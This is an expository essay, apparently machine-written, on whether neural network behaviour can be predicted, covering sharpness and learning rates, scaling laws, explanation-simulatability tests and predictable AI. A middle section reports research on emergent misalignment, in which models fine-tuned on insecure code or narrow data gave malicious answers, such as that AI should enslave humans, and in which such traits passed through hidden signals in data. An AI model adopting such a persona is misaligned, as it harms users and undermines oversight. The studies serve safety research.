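With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a sharpness of 19, each step multiplies x, the network's position relative to the bottom of the valley, by −0.9. The network jumps from one side of the valley to the other but gets closer to the bottom. With a sharpness of 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and the jumps get bigger. The boundary between shrinking and growing jumps is a sharpness of 2/η, or 20.

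In experiments, the sharpness typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. Halving the learning rate to 0.05 should therefore make the sharpness level off near 40. Researchers can partly explain why it levels off. Real valleys are not perfect parabolas, and as the jumps grow, they push the network towards places where the valley is less sharp. Nobody can fully explain why the sharpness rises before that. The simple version of the rule also applies only when every training step uses all the data, while large models use a small batch at a time.

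The scaling laws are less well understood. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict exponents such as 0.34 and 0.28 from the data and the architecture. Like Kepler's laws before Newton, the scaling laws fit observations but lack a theory that explains them, and anyone who switches to a very different kind of data has to fit them again.

Some people think such a theory is impossible because researchers have looked for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are easy to repeat, and that other sciences took decades too. Others object that language models are far more complicated than anything the theory covers. Simon and colleagues accept this, but say a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole, as the rules for learning rates are. They also answer people who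 expect AI systems to work out the theory themselves, saying that humans will still need to understand it to oversee those systems.

Critics also object that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to explain what matters, which is how a model behaves. Simon and colleagues concede more in reply to this objection. They answer that scientists can study networks at the level of physics, biology or psychology, and that learning mechanics belongs to the physics level. They place it furthest from questions about a model's personality and goals, and hope that research on the mechanisms inside trained networks will connect the two.

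Lillicrap and Kording had been more doubtful about borrowing from physics, much as Hayek was about markets. Unlike the atoms in a gas, each cell in a brain may be different and carry the effects of a lifetime. This objection barely weakens predictions of the loss, which have already succeeded. It is more serious for anyone who hopes to use similar averages to find out what a network has learned about balloons, or whether it will give truthful answers.

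### A side effect of insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that few people seem to have expected. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally gave helpful answers, by training it a little further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

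How often the model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected, but only 6 per cent on 48 that they had fixed in advance. In a control experiment that presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. It therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

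After a surprising result, people easily persuade themselves that they would have predicted it. To guard against this, Betley and colleagues surveyed researchers before releasing their paper. They asked the researchers to rate how surprising each result on a long list would be, without saying which ones were real. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. The survey did not measure how accurately they could forecast such experiments in general, but it is better evidence of what they expected than their memories would be.

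The result counts against the idea that people understand a network once they know how it was built and trained. Betley and colleagues had chosen the training examples themselves, and people in the field knew the general architecture, objective and learning rule. They could have predicted that the loss on insecure code would fall, but they failed to predict how the training would generalise, which depended on what the model had already learned.

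Other researchers soon found similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three versions of a model, fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, finance and sport respectively. They gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of questions outside those areas. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on lists of numbers produced by a misaligned one. The second model could become misaligned too, even when the researchers had first removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

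There are two main explanations of why training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour on unrelated ones. One is that the model treats the examples as evidence about their author. Someone who provides insecure code without warning is probably careless or malicious, and a model that has learned to imitate many kinds of author shifts towards imitating that kind in everything it writes. This would explain why presenting the code as teaching material makes such a difference. The other is that some of the changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

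*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested these explanations by intervening on a model with 14 billion weights. Before any fine-tuning, the model had a pattern of internal activity associated with different personas. When the researchers removed this pattern throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added it to a model that had never been fine-tuned, misaligned answers rose with the amount added, up to 45.4 per cent. Removing it only from the updates to the weights made almost no difference. By Woodward's standard, this is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers both removed and added the supposed cause and the effect changed accordingly.

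But this evidence comes from a single model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that the reason for the spread is still contested because researchers have tested rival explanations on different models and data. It also says that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

Some emergent misalignment looks predictable now that people know about it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This could help people decide which questions to check, but it does not show that anybody could have foreseen the problem. Arvan, like Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, worries about behaviour that no test could reveal beforehand. A few questions were enough to reveal emergent misalignment,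 but people first needed a reason to put questions about humanity to a model that wrote bad code.

### Explanations that help people predict

Many methods are meant to explain why a network gave a particular answer. A *simulatability test* checks whether such an explanation helps people predict what the network will do. Suppose a network refuses a loan and the explanation is that the applicant has too much debt. The experimenter halves the debt, changes nothing else and asks people whether the network will now approve the loan. If 70 per cent answer correctly without the explanation and 71 per cent with it, the explanation has hardly helped them predict the network's answer, even if it sounds convincing.

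In *Micro-entries*, Block and Ragan (2020) describe prediction tasks as a concrete way to measure how well users understand a system, but they warn that a user may predict the right output without knowing why it occurs. They suggest also asking users how confident they are and having them explain their predictions.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's answers on text and tabular data. They found clear benefits in very few cases. One method, which approximates a network near a given input by a simple weighted sum, helped people predict its answers on tabular data. Another, which shows people similar cases from the training data, helped them predict its answers to altered inputs. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones would help them, which fits Rozenblit and Keil's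 work on the illusion of explanatory depth.

Language models can also generate explanations of their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it then answers that they can't, its explanation was a poor guide to its behaviour, even though the answer about penguins is correct. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* and found that models' explanations often led to wrong predictions. Explanations that people found more plausible were not more reliable.

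Newer results are more encouraging. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test from yes-or-no questions to longer answers. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise an altered news article, but there was much more room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models and found that the models' explanations substantially improved predictions of their answers to related questions. The researchers still judged 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations to be badly misleading.

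These tests mostly alter the input and leave the network as it is, so they concern environmental changes. An explanation could help someone predict every answer about loans without helping them predict what fine-tuning the network on insecure code would do. The results also depend on which alterations the experimenter chooses. If she changes only the applicant's debt, an explanation that mentions debt will do well even if the network also relies on the applicant's postcode.

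### Predicting where a system will work

Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, think it is often enough to predict whether a system will do its job safely and correctly, without predicting everything it does along the way. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know whether it will get her home, but not when it will change lanes. Similarly, a spectator can predict that a chess engine will win without knowing its moves.

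An average success rate doesn't give her this information. Imagine two cars that each complete 62.5 per cent of their journeys. One succeeds whenever there is no fog and fails whenever there is, and the other fails at random. The *Brier score* measures the error of such forecasts by averaging (f − o)² over all journeys, where f is the forecast probability of success and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Someone who checks the weather can forecast the first car perfectly and score 0. For the second car, the best she can do is to forecast 0.625 every time, which gives an average error of

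0.625 × 0.375² + 0.375 × 0.625² ≈ 0.23.

The first car is much more useful, because she can take the train when it is foggy. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that developers should prioritize predictability over average performance. But predictability alone is not enough. They describe a program that always sends complaints to the wrong department, so anyone can predict perfectly that it will fail.

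The proposal does not require knowing how the system works. An earlier version, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), distinguishes it from research that models a system's mechanisms or causes. A second program can learn from past journeys when the car is likely to fail, and the same method can work for systems whose inner workings nobody understands. In this respect the approach resembles that of Hendry's school of econometrics, which hoped to control an economy without knowing its structure.

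It also has the same weakness when conditions change. A program that has learned to predict more failures in fog may be unable to predict how the car will handle its first snowstorm. An engineer who knows that the car's cameras can't detect lane markings in fog can predict that snow on the road will cause trouble too. The engineer can also predict that a new sensor that detects the markings through fog might not help in snow. If the manufacturer installs the sensor, the program's forecasts for foggy days will be too pessimistic until it has data from enough new journeys.
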